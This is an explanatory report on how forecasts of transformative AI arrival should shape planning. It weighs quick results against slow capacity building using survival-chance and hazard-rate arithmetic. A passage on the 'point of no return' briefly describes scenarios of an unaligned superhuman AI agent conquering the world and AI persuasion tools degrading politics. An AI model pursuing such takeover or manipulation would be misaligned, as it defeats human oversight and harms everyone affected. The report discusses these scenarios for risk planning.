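# How Short AI Timelines Change the Choice Between Quick Results and Building Capacity

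## Timelines, payoff times and the choice they force

People who try to influence how advanced AI affects the world, such as safety researchers, policy staff and the donors who fund them, have to decide how far ahead to plan. Some of their work has an effect within months, while other work takes years and may come too late if AI changes the world first. For example, a researcher might have to choose between publishing a short paper on AI safety this year and spending five years building a research group. The group would probably do more good in the end, since it would keep producing papers and its members would start their own groups. But this would happen only if enough years remain, and the researcher cannot know how many there are.

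An *AI timeline* is a person's probability distribution over when *transformative AI* arrives, meaning AI capable enough to cause civilisation-wide change. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord gives some rough markers for this point: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this point because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to face serious disruption. The *payoff time* of a piece of work is the time from starting it until it has had most of its effect. That might be a year for the paper and five or more for the group. Ord estimates about five years for a book, including the wait for the publisher and another year or so for readers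 to act on it.

*Direct work* is work on the problem itself, such as safety research or drafting a policy. *Capacity building* increases what people can do later, through training, recruitment, new organisations or savings. Capacity building usually has the longer payoff time, but not always. A three-month course that places its graduates in safety jobs is capacity building that produces results quickly, and foundational research is direct work that can take a decade to matter.

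*Near-term prioritisation* means favouring work with a short payoff time. It is largely unrelated to "neartermism", a label in the effective altruism movement for prioritising people alive today over future generations. Someone who cares mostly about people born centuries from now could still choose the short paper because they think the next three years will determine what those people inherit.

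### Why a timeline is a distribution

Treating the middle of a timeline as a deadline is a mistake. The blog Multiplier illustrates this with a person considering a two-year master's degree in public policy from January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year, up to 2036, than if they went straight into an entry-level policy job. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, skipping the degree gives seven years of work. Taking it gives five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven, so the two options tie.

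Now let the date vary. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the degree has cost two years of work and returned nothing. If it has not arrived by the end of 2036, the degree is ahead by 11.2 to 10. The answer depends on how much probability lies on each side of 2033, and with the blog's own spread of dates the degree narrowly wins. (That is before the blog adjusts for leverage, meaning how much a unit of effort improves the outcome, and for decision importance, the share of outcome-shaping decisions that falls in each period.)

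A single date also misrepresents what forecasters believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is among the best-known proponents of short timelines. Ord reproduces his distribution from early 2026 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". It peaked in 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile 2027 and his 90th percentile somewhere after 2050. Most people who hear only the median, "four years", will think of a much narrower range, three to five years.

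Ord thinks almost everyone should hold a distribution about this wide. He argues that well-informed people disagree, and that anyone with a narrow range has to assume that few of their peers see the matter more clearly than they do. This is a good reason to hold a wide distribution, but it doesn't settle where the middle should be. Some of the disagreement also comes from people forecasting different events, and averaging their dates would treat different definitions as uncertainty about the future.

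### Survival chance and hazard rate

Two quantities make a timeline usable for planning. The *survival chance*, written S(t), is the probability that transformative AI will not have arrived t years from now. The *hazard rate* is the chance that it arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet.

Suppose the hazard rate is a steady 10% a year. Then S(1) is 0.90, S(2) is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, S(5) is 0.59 and S(10) is 0.35. The researcher's paper has a 90% chance of being ready in time, and the research group has a 59% chance. If we make the crude assumption that late work is worth nothing, the group has to be worth about one and a half times as much as the paper to be the better choice. At a hazard rate of 30% a year, S(1) is 0.70 and S(5) is only 0.17, so the group has to be worth more than four times as much.

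Real forecasts do not have a steady hazard rate. Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution by US presidential term, and the last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Term ending | Chance of arrival in the term | Survival chance at its end | Chance of arrival in the term, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 28% |
| January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 49% |
| January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 35% |

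The hazard rate averages roughly 10% a year in the first term, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. It falls in the third term because, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2033, the arguments for fast progress were probably wrong. A planner therefore has to keep updating the rate, lowering it after uneventful years and raising it after news of faster progress.

### Forecasts in late 2026

News of that kind came in November 2026, and the forecasts that moved most belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It works with three thresholds:

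- An **Automated Coder** is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

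In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. It also specified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would not make them wrong. In the same post, Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems with the model.

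METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had spent eleven weeks studying how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

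Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimates to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Their August models had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the set. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

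There are several reasons for caution about this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The findings also concern a single company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were unlikely to overturn the main conclusion. Their methods put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because most of the methods start from METR's estimates or Anthropic's own figures.

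In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if development continues unchecked. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or would fail if 2027 passed uneventfully.

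Other forecasts are much later, and for different events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median of 2050 from an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. According to the Institute's June 2026 write-up, that date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the year by which the panel would give AGI even odds without that condition is probably later. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the question about the first general AI system requires it to pass several tests, including a long adversarial Turing test and the assembly of a model car. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a Metaculus median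 of 2033 early in the year, and the platform's own list showed October 2032 in late July.

| Forecaster | When made | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project authors (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| The same authors | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
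| Brendan Halstead (AI Futures Project) | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, at the fastest feasible pace |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher (Multiplier) | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | About 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Metaculus (TechBullion) | Early 2026 | First general AI system | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
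| Toby Ord (Forethought) | Early 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (Lee) | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the panel defines it | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

Only the AI Futures Project's November forecasts take METR's findings into account. The panel's late date is also somewhat suspect because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that nearly every group had expected it to be slower. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest behind. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue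 by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. However, these errors concerned test scores and revenue, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Since transformative AI is defined by how large its effects on the world are, there is less reason to move the later dates earlier than the benchmark results alone would suggest.

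Some of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of AGI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind. She suspects that many people who don't worry about extinction expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to change the physical world for a very long time. Other forecasts don't define AGI at all. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining the term, so nobody can score the prediction.

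The researcher choosing between the paper and the group should plan around the date when the work stops being useful. On Ord's view, that is when civilisation-wide change begins. Mowshowitz also lists an event that could come earlier, the point after which human decisions can no longer change what happens. A researcher who thinks automated AI research leads to that point within months should plan around the Superhuman AI Researcher dates. One who expects factories, laboratories and institutions to slow everything down has more time, even if the two agree about every benchmark.

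### What "short timelines" used to mean

According to Cotra, people a decade ago often argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. In the Forethought essay, Ord draws on the policy researcher Helen Toner to explain that before ChatGPT, short timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years, and people usually concluded that preparation should start at once because it takes so long. Long timelines meant no sign of AGI in the next 30 years. In 2026, Ord used Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, as his example of a long timeline. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which would have counted as close to short before ChatGPT.

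Older advice therefore has to be read with its date in mind. A 2016 recommendation for "short timelines" may well have been based on a median of 15 years until transformative AI. At a constant hazard rate, a five-year project would then have a 79% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. With a median of three years, which would count as short now, the same project has a 31% chance.

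## The argument for finishing planned work sooner

Someone whose five-year project has only a 31% chance of finishing in time has an obvious reason to shorten it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Transformative AI may well arrive before the work pays off.
2. Work that pays off after it arrives is worth much less.
3. People can bring the work forward at an acceptable cost.

People use this argument to recommend finishing current projects faster, choosing shorter projects, or not starting any long ones. These recommendations are easy to confuse, but a student can rush to finish a doctorate and still think that some people should start one.

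Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), a post that draws on workshops with around 50 participants, mostly recommends speed. Jurkovic suggests that anyone who plans to do one thing to prepare for another should consider skipping the first step. For example, someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning company to earn the credentials for a leading one might do better to apply to the leading company now. He doesn't rule out long projects, but he thinks people should treat them as less promising than they would be if AGI were 20 years away.

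Two years later, Jurkovic was telling people to switch plans. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), he put the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were not on plans likely to pay off within 6–12 months, and wanted them to press AI companies or the California government to pause development or slow it a lot. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, published similar advice by Rob Wiblin for AI company staff in October 2026. He asked them to check whether their current project was still their best opportunity to delay self-improving AI or stop it from going badly, and to move immediately if it wasn't. Some people who follow this advice will have to leave work unfinished.

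### How much quality a faster finish is worth

If a piece of work is worth V when it takes effect in time and nothing when it is late, its expected value is V × S(L), where L is the payoff time and S(L) is the probability that the work takes effect in time. Ord applies this reasoning to books. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have its effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

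Now suppose the author could cut the five years to three by writing a worse book. If the faster version loses a fraction q of its quality, the two versions tie when (1 − q) × S(3) = S(5). The largest loss worth accepting is therefore:

q = 1 − S(5)/S(3)

Ord's 80% interval starts at three years, which makes S(3) about 0.90. With S(5) at 0.80, the break-even loss is about 11%. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gives roughly 0.73 for S(3) and 0.50 for S(5), so the break-even loss is about 32%. Both results are approximations from a few percentiles, and the two forecasts concern different thresholds. If Kokotajlo's median fell early in 2030 rather than at the end of it, his break-even loss would be several points higher. Even so, an author should turn down a faster book that is 80% as good on Ord's timeline, but take it on Kokotajlo's.

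The formula leaves out the time the author saves if she finishes sooner by doing less, and the money she spends if she finishes sooner by hiring help.

If the hazard rate is constant, the survival chance is S(t) = exp(−h·t), where h is the continuous hazard rate (about 0.105 for a 10% chance of arrival each year). Saving d years then justifies a quality loss of up to 1 − exp(−h·d). This limit doesn't depend on the project's length, so saving six months justifies the same proportional loss of quality on a one-year project as on a ten-year one.

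| Chance of arrival each year | Break-even loss for one month saved | For six months saved | For two years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| 30% | 3% | 16% | 51% |
| 50% | 6% | 29% | 75% |

Urgency therefore depends on the hazard rate between the new finishing date and the old one, not on the median. Suppose two planners both have a median of five years. Anna thinks the hazard is a constant 13% a year, while Ben is certain that transformative AI will arrive between four and six years from now. If each can cut a project from three years to one, Anna should accept a quality loss of up to 24%, and Ben should accept none because he expects both versions to be finished in time. If each can cut a project from six years to four, Anna's answer is still 24%, but Ben should accept almost any loss because he expects only the faster version to be finished in time.

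The AI Futures Project's November forecasts put a lot of risk in 2027. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Spread evenly over the months from their post to the end of 2027, that is a hazard of about 3–7% a month, so finishing a month sooner would justify a quality loss of about the same size. An even spread is unrealistic because it puts as much risk in this December as in the next. The true figure is probably lower for work due early in 2027 and higher for work due late in the year.

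Most other people would use a lower rate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear existential risks from AI, the consensus is that the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. A planner should also drop the November forecasts' assumption of no deliberate slowdown, because a pause would give slow projects more time. Allowing for delays can change a forecast a lot. In the comments on his 2024 post, Jurkovic gave a median of 2027 for AGI and expected superintelligence soon after it, but his median for superintelligence was around mid-2029, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war.

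### Finishing, switching and starting

The same arithmetic shows when to finish a project and when to drop it. Suppose a policy researcher is a year away from completing a report worth 10 units, and could instead do a six-month project worth 8. At a hazard of 30% a year, the report is worth 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 and the new project 8 × 0.84 = 6.7, so she should finish the report. At 50% a year, the new project is worth more, 5.7 to 5.0. But if she would need three months to find the new project, its value falls to 4.8, and she should again finish the report. (This ignores what she could do with the time left over after the shorter project, which counts in its favour.) People who give up a promising project to look for a faster one often forget to count the time the search takes.

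The years already spent on a project matter to this choice only because they usually leave less work to do. A doctoral student with four months left has a short project to finish, however long the whole degree takes.

A policy of starting no long projects is much harder to justify. A long project has to be 1/S(L) times as valuable as one that pays off immediately to be worth choosing. For a five-year project, that is 1.25 times on Ord's timeline and about twice on Kokotajlo's, counting from early 2026. A project due in January 2037 would have to be about four times as valuable on Kokotajlo's figures. These ratios are demanding, but Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He offers no data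 for this, and the share would be smaller with shorter timelines than his. Even so, the survival discount rules out long projects with a small advantage but not exceptional ones.

### The point of no return

So far, this report has treated the arrival of transformative AI as the deadline, but the chance to influence it may end earlier. Similarly, in many legislatures the last day to introduce a bill falls well before the session ends, so anyone who wants a new law has to plan around the earlier date.

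Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, calls the equivalent date for AI the *point of no return*. He defines it as the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and gives three examples of how it could come early:

- A company has a superhuman AI agent that it has not released and that nobody knows how to align, meaning to give it the aims its makers intend. Rivals will soon build and deploy their own, and there isn't time to persuade them of the danger. The AI might take years to conquer the world, but nobody can now prevent it.
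- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI tools for persuasion have made politics so tribal that companies and governments will not take the risk seriously. AI is not very capable yet at anything else.

In the last two cases, the point of no return comes while AI is still well short of being transformative, so a career plan that seems to have a year to spare might have none.

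An earlier deadline makes any given project less likely to finish in time, but it does not always justify a greater loss of quality. If the point of no return comes a fixed time before transformative AI and the hazard rate is constant, the break-even loss stays the same, because it depends only on the time saved. If the hazard rate is rising, the break-even loss rises too, because the years saved fall in a riskier period. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, cutting a project from four years to two justified a loss of about 25%. A point of no return one year before arrival would raise that to about 32%, the same as for cutting a project from five years to three with no such point.

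People's influence may also disappear gradually, and Kokotajlo allows that the loss may have begun years ago. A gradual loss has the same effect as a higher hazard rate. If the chance of arrival is 10% a year and people's influence also shrinks by 10% a year, saving two years justifies a quality loss of up to 34%, instead of 19%.

There is some evidence that influence is growing. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, notes that Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both want tighter limits on AI, and that people with power are listening more than ever. A campaign that would have failed in 2024 might have lost nothing by waiting. But she thinks the point of no return could come within 12–18 months, which would make 2027 the last year most people outside the top ranks of AI companies could make a difference. By "no return" she means that companies could have uncontrollable models that are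 smarter than people in every way. Kokotajlo's definition is broader and also covers a world that has lost the political means to respond.

The deadline also varies from person to person. In the scenario Jurkovic describes in a 2024 post, safety researchers outside the AI companies become irrelevant first, because secrecy widens the gap between public and private knowledge. Company staff continue to supervise the AI systems that do the research, but by the end of 2028 they can contribute nothing technical. Company leaders can still decide how much computing power goes to safety. An outside researcher who plans around the arrival of superintelligence may therefore overestimate how much time they have left to contribute.

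Jurkovic's newer advice to look for results within 6–12 months also depends on an early point of no return. If the median forecast for superintelligence is early 2028, a 12-month project has a better than even chance of finishing first, so the survival discount alone would not rule it out. He gives this advice because he thinks AI will probably speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. In many of the cases where the leading company has not solved alignment by then, he thinks only a pause or a drastic slowdown in the next 6–12 months would avert catastrophe. Someone who thinks governments could still impose a pause after research has sped up has much less reason to abandon a two-year project. If a campaign for a pause succeeded, slower projects would also have more time to produce results.

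### What late work is still worth

Work finished late can lose its value because nobody is in a position to use it or because AI can do it better. Jurkovic stresses the second reason in a 2024 post, arguing that only things that have to happen before AGI matter, because "AGI can do the rest".

In some fields this kind of loss could come well before transformative AI. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports a talk that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, gave to young researchers in June. He warned them that one prompt to a new model may soon surpass two years of their work, and advised them to choose research questions that benefit as computing power grows.

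Narayanan (2026), a Princeton computer scientist who treats AI as a "normal technology", disagrees that there will be a sharp break. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, though, and says his framework holds only until some discontinuity such as self-improving AI. If he is right, work finished late will lose its value slowly. Kokotajlo worries about people losing control rather than losing their jobs, so this argument doesn't address his concern.

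The break-even loss is very sensitive to how much value late work keeps. Suppose it keeps a fraction k. The expected value becomes V × [S(L) + k × (1 − S(L))]. If k is one half rather than zero, the break-even loss for finishing in three years instead of five falls from 32% to 13% on Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, and from 11% to 5% on Ord's. Two people with identical timelines could therefore disagree about whether to hurry because they expect late work to keep different amounts of its value.

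The right value of k depends on the work. A technique for supervising the first automated researchers has almost no value if it arrives after they have taken over the research. It also has to be used, and Jurkovic advises researchers outside the AI companies to multiply the importance of their work by the chance that someone inside will implement it. A book loses nearly as much value by being late, because its readers need time to act on it. Ord says many people working on the biggest risks told him his book *The Precipice* inspired them to do so, but someone who reads such a book a month before transformative AI can do little with it.

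A law has to take effect in time, but it then keeps working. California's requirement that the biggest AI companies publicly report how they manage certain risks would still bind them during the transition, as long as the state could enforce it. A trained official might be more useful during the transition than before it, because governments will face their hardest decisions then. Partial training is also worth something, unlike a half-finished book, which is usually worth very little. Jurkovic suggests judging your reputation by whether important decision-makers would call you first with a question. An adviser they trust stays useful for as long as humans make the decisions. Officials and advisers therefore have less to gain from hurrying than people who design safety techniques, even if they all expect transformative AI in the same year.

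### Which work people can bring forward

Some work is easy to speed up because part of the plan was unnecessary, like the year spent earning credentials in Jurkovic's example. Other work includes unavoidable waiting, which takes up much of Ord's five years for a book. The author controls only the planning and writing.

Releasing results in stages can preserve more of a project's value. At a hazard of 10% a year, a five-year project that delivers everything at the end keeps 59% of its value. If it delivered equal amounts of value throughout the five years, it would keep about 78%. AI safety researchers already work partly in this way. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they publish their own papers in step with the latest model releases instead of going through traditional academic channels. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains there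 that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. Working this way may lower the quality of the research, and these figures show only how large a loss would be acceptable.

Institutions are especially hard to build quickly. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) warns that AI could do a large share of valuable cognitive work within five to ten years, or sooner, and that building institutions to manage the results takes time. If a task takes four years however hard people work, they can only finish it earlier by starting earlier. Short timelines can therefore be a reason to begin a long project immediately.

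### Is it safer to be early?

People who are unsure of their timeline often prefer to plan for an early date, because missing a deadline seems worse than finishing ahead of it. Someone who plans for three years and turns out to have ten can use the other seven, but a ten-year plan may have produced nothing if it is cut off after three.

Work on an early scenario also has to come first, because people can turn to later scenarios afterwards but can't go back. Suppose 100 researchers think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 10. To give each scenario 500 person-years of work, they would have to spend all of the first five years on the early one, then turn to the late one if AI hasn't arrived. This assumes that equal effort is the right goal. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that people should also consider how much their effort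 would achieve in each scenario.

*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post from January 2025, uses the asymmetry to argue that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could be enough to make short timelines a top priority, because people who plan for them often lose little if AGI comes later. The argument depends on how often that is true. Suppose a short project is worth 10 whenever AGI comes, and a long one is worth 15 but only in the 70% of cases where there is time. The long project is then slightly better, with an expected value of 10.5. But the short project is the better choice if the person can finish it and still have time to do most of the long one. So the asymmetry strongly favors early work only when that work leaves later options intact.

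The argument for finishing sooner fails when early work goes out of date. The LessWrong post *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares AI safety research to space travel, where a probe launched in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025 because it has better propulsion. The author reviewed the papers they had contributed to in 2024 and judged that half were mistimed, even though conferences had accepted them or probably would, and some were heavily cited. One paper tested attacks and defences on models that were already outdated, and the author thought a 2026 version would take less work and produce more relevant results.

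The post suggests assuming that coding time will halve each year. Before starting a big technical project, a researcher should be able to explain why it has to happen this year and not in two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering time. If a project is all coding and would take 12 months now, waiting two years cuts the work to three months but delays completion by 15 months. At a hazard of 10% a year, the delay reduces the project's expected value by about 12%, and at 30% a year by about 36%. In return, the researcher gets nine months for other work. At the lower rate that is an excellent trade for most people, while at the higher rate it depends on what else they could do. One commenter worried that people who wait for the best moment might misjudge it and wait too long, a mistake that would do more damage at a higher hazard rate.

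The asymmetry also fails when the early choice is hard to reverse. A person who leaves a degree, spends their savings or stakes their credibility on a date may be worse off if that date passes, which is why Mowshowitz wants every plan for 2027 to have a fallback. It also fails for work that grows over time. If transformative AI takes fifteen years to arrive and someone puts off founding a research field for three years to work on quick projects, the field will have twelve years to grow instead of fifteen, and it will lose the years when it would have been largest.

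## When building capacity still pays

How much a research field loses by starting late depends on how many years it would have had for growth. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk does the most good. He found one reason to do the work late and four to do it early.

The reason to wait is what he calls *nearsightedness*. People understand distant problems poorly, so early work on them is more likely to be misdirected. His example is a woman who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. By the end she might learn that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the work without her, or that policy mattered more. She couldn't be blamed for not foreseeing this, but she would have achieved more by waiting until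 she understood the problem better.

Two of the reasons to act early are *course setting* and *self-improvement*. Course setting means finding out that a plan is wrong and changing it. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, the waste grows every year until someone notices. Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more early in a career than late because there are more years to use it, and the same is true of political influence or a better-run organisation.

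*Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought money in the stock market might buy twice as much work after two or three decades. He thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours, because new members recruit others. The last effect is *serial depth*. Builders can't start the tenth floor until the ninth is standing, and some research may also have stages that must be done in order, however many people work on it. Ord was least sure of this effect, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, which is little reason to start decades ahead.

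He concluded that people should build capacity first and leave most direct research for later. Money, influence and committed people can go to whichever problem turns out to matter, so their value depends little on seeing far ahead. He thought it plausible that direct research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much if done early. He made exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was real, give the subject academic credibility, or keep a young movement from becoming too abstract to hold people's interest.

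### Advice for a thirty-year wait

Ord expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers.

The growth argument depends heavily on how many years are available. For one hour of recruiting to become a hundred hours of work in 25 to 35 years, the total has to grow by 14–20% a year. At those rates, it reaches only about two hours in five years. Recruiting would still beat direct work, but by a factor of about two rather than a hundred, even ignoring the chance that AI arrives first.

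Nearsightedness has also become a weaker reason to wait. In 2014 a safety researcher had to guess what kind of system she would eventually face, while today she can run experiments on models that might be similar to it. That helps most if transformative AI comes soon. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years earlier, and he expects the next nine years to bring changes of similar size. Technical work aimed at the AI of 2035 may therefore be misdirected for the same reasons as work done in 2014.

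Ord's reasoning from 2014 now supports more direct work than it did then. He expected this shift, though over decades. He thought the best career advice would move from building a movement and setting its course, to gathering flexible resources, and then to specialist technical work.

### How much better a slow project has to be

The survival discount gives a simple test for any slow project. It is worth choosing over a fast one if

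value of slow project / value of fast project > S(short) / S(long)

where "short" and "long" are the two payoff times. On Ord's timeline, a five-year project still has to be worth roughly 1.25 times as much when the alternative takes a year instead of paying off immediately, if we ignore the small risk in the first year. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast the figure falls from about 2 to 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. Both numbers are approximate.

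The AI Futures Project's November forecasts change this result less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI surpasses top experts before 2028, which is the middle of the project's range, and that the hazard then falls to 15% a year. A five-year project would have to be 3.8 times as good as one that pays off immediately, but only 1.9 times as good as one that finishes at the end of 2027, because the one-year project is exposed to the same risk in 2027. The new forecasts are therefore a strong reason to choose work that pays off within months, but a much weaker reason to replace a five-year plan with a one-year plan.

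Ord's examples of slow projects in *Broad Timelines* include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, making a major career change, rising through a government department and training promising students. He says that if people count only the next three years, most of these are worse choices than something quicker.

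After publishing *The Precipice*, Toby Ord thought the critical moment was too close for him to write another book. He now believes he gave this argument too much weight, since he puts the chance that a new book would come too late at only about one in five.

Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes 5 to 10 years, it stays best about half the time. On his own timeline, such an option has to beat the fast alternative by a factor of 1.25 to about 1.7, so his guess implies that the typical person's slow option is already ahead by roughly that much. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, the factor runs from about 2 to nearly 4, and far fewer people have an option that good. Ord also allows that direct work may count for more now because the field is neglected, which would raise the required factor further.

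Toby Ord supports his case with slow projects that succeeded. In 2009, he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show how large the payoff can be, but to know how often slow projects succeed, we would also need to count the movements that stalled and the fields that nobody joined.

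### Growth against hazard

Many slow projects are valuable because they compound. Suppose a community's capacity grows at a rate g while it builds, and the community can switch to direct work at any time. If the hazard rate is h, building for t more years multiplies the expected capacity at the switch by exp((g − h)t). Continuing to build is therefore worthwhile as long as g is greater than h.

The condition is slightly stricter with yearly percentages, because capacity that grows by 20% and has a 10% chance of coming too late is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much after a year. The last two columns below show a community's capacity after five years, starting from 1, multiplied by the chance that it has five years.

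| Chance of arrival each year | Growth needed to break even | Result at 20% growth | Result at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 43% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The AI safety field has grown quickly by this standard. By rough counts, AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, an increase of about 40% a year. The technical side has grown more slowly, at about 21% a year since 2010. These counts leave out many academics and company researchers who do safety work without using the label, so the totals are probably too low. Both growth rates are well above the hazard in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, which averages 10–15% a year, but neither would be high enough for 2027 if the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right.

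However, g should include only the growth that an extra hour of capacity building causes, because the field would have grown somewhat anyway. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours attributes some of the increase to the arrival of advanced language models, which raised general interest in AI, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without deliberate effort. It cites a survey in which over 60% of respondents named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their choice of path.

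That survey came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, its staff ran surveys in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate their own grants, and asked people who were already doing relevant work or seemed likely to. The surveys are decent evidence that programmes influence careers, but they can't show how many of these people would have entered the field by another route, or how many others took a course and then did something else.

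Growth also slows down. Once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, each new member costs more effort. If growth follows the standard S-shaped curve, with an initial rate g and a ceiling K, the growth rate at size C is g × (1 − C/K). Setting this equal to the hazard rate gives the size at which to stop:

C/K = 1 − h/g

If g is 30% and h is 10%, a community should build capacity until it reaches two-thirds of its ceiling, then switch to direct work. If h is 20%, it should switch at one-third. If h is above g, it should not build at all. In practice, a community would switch gradually, because the first few people doing direct work are usually much more productive than the hundredth.

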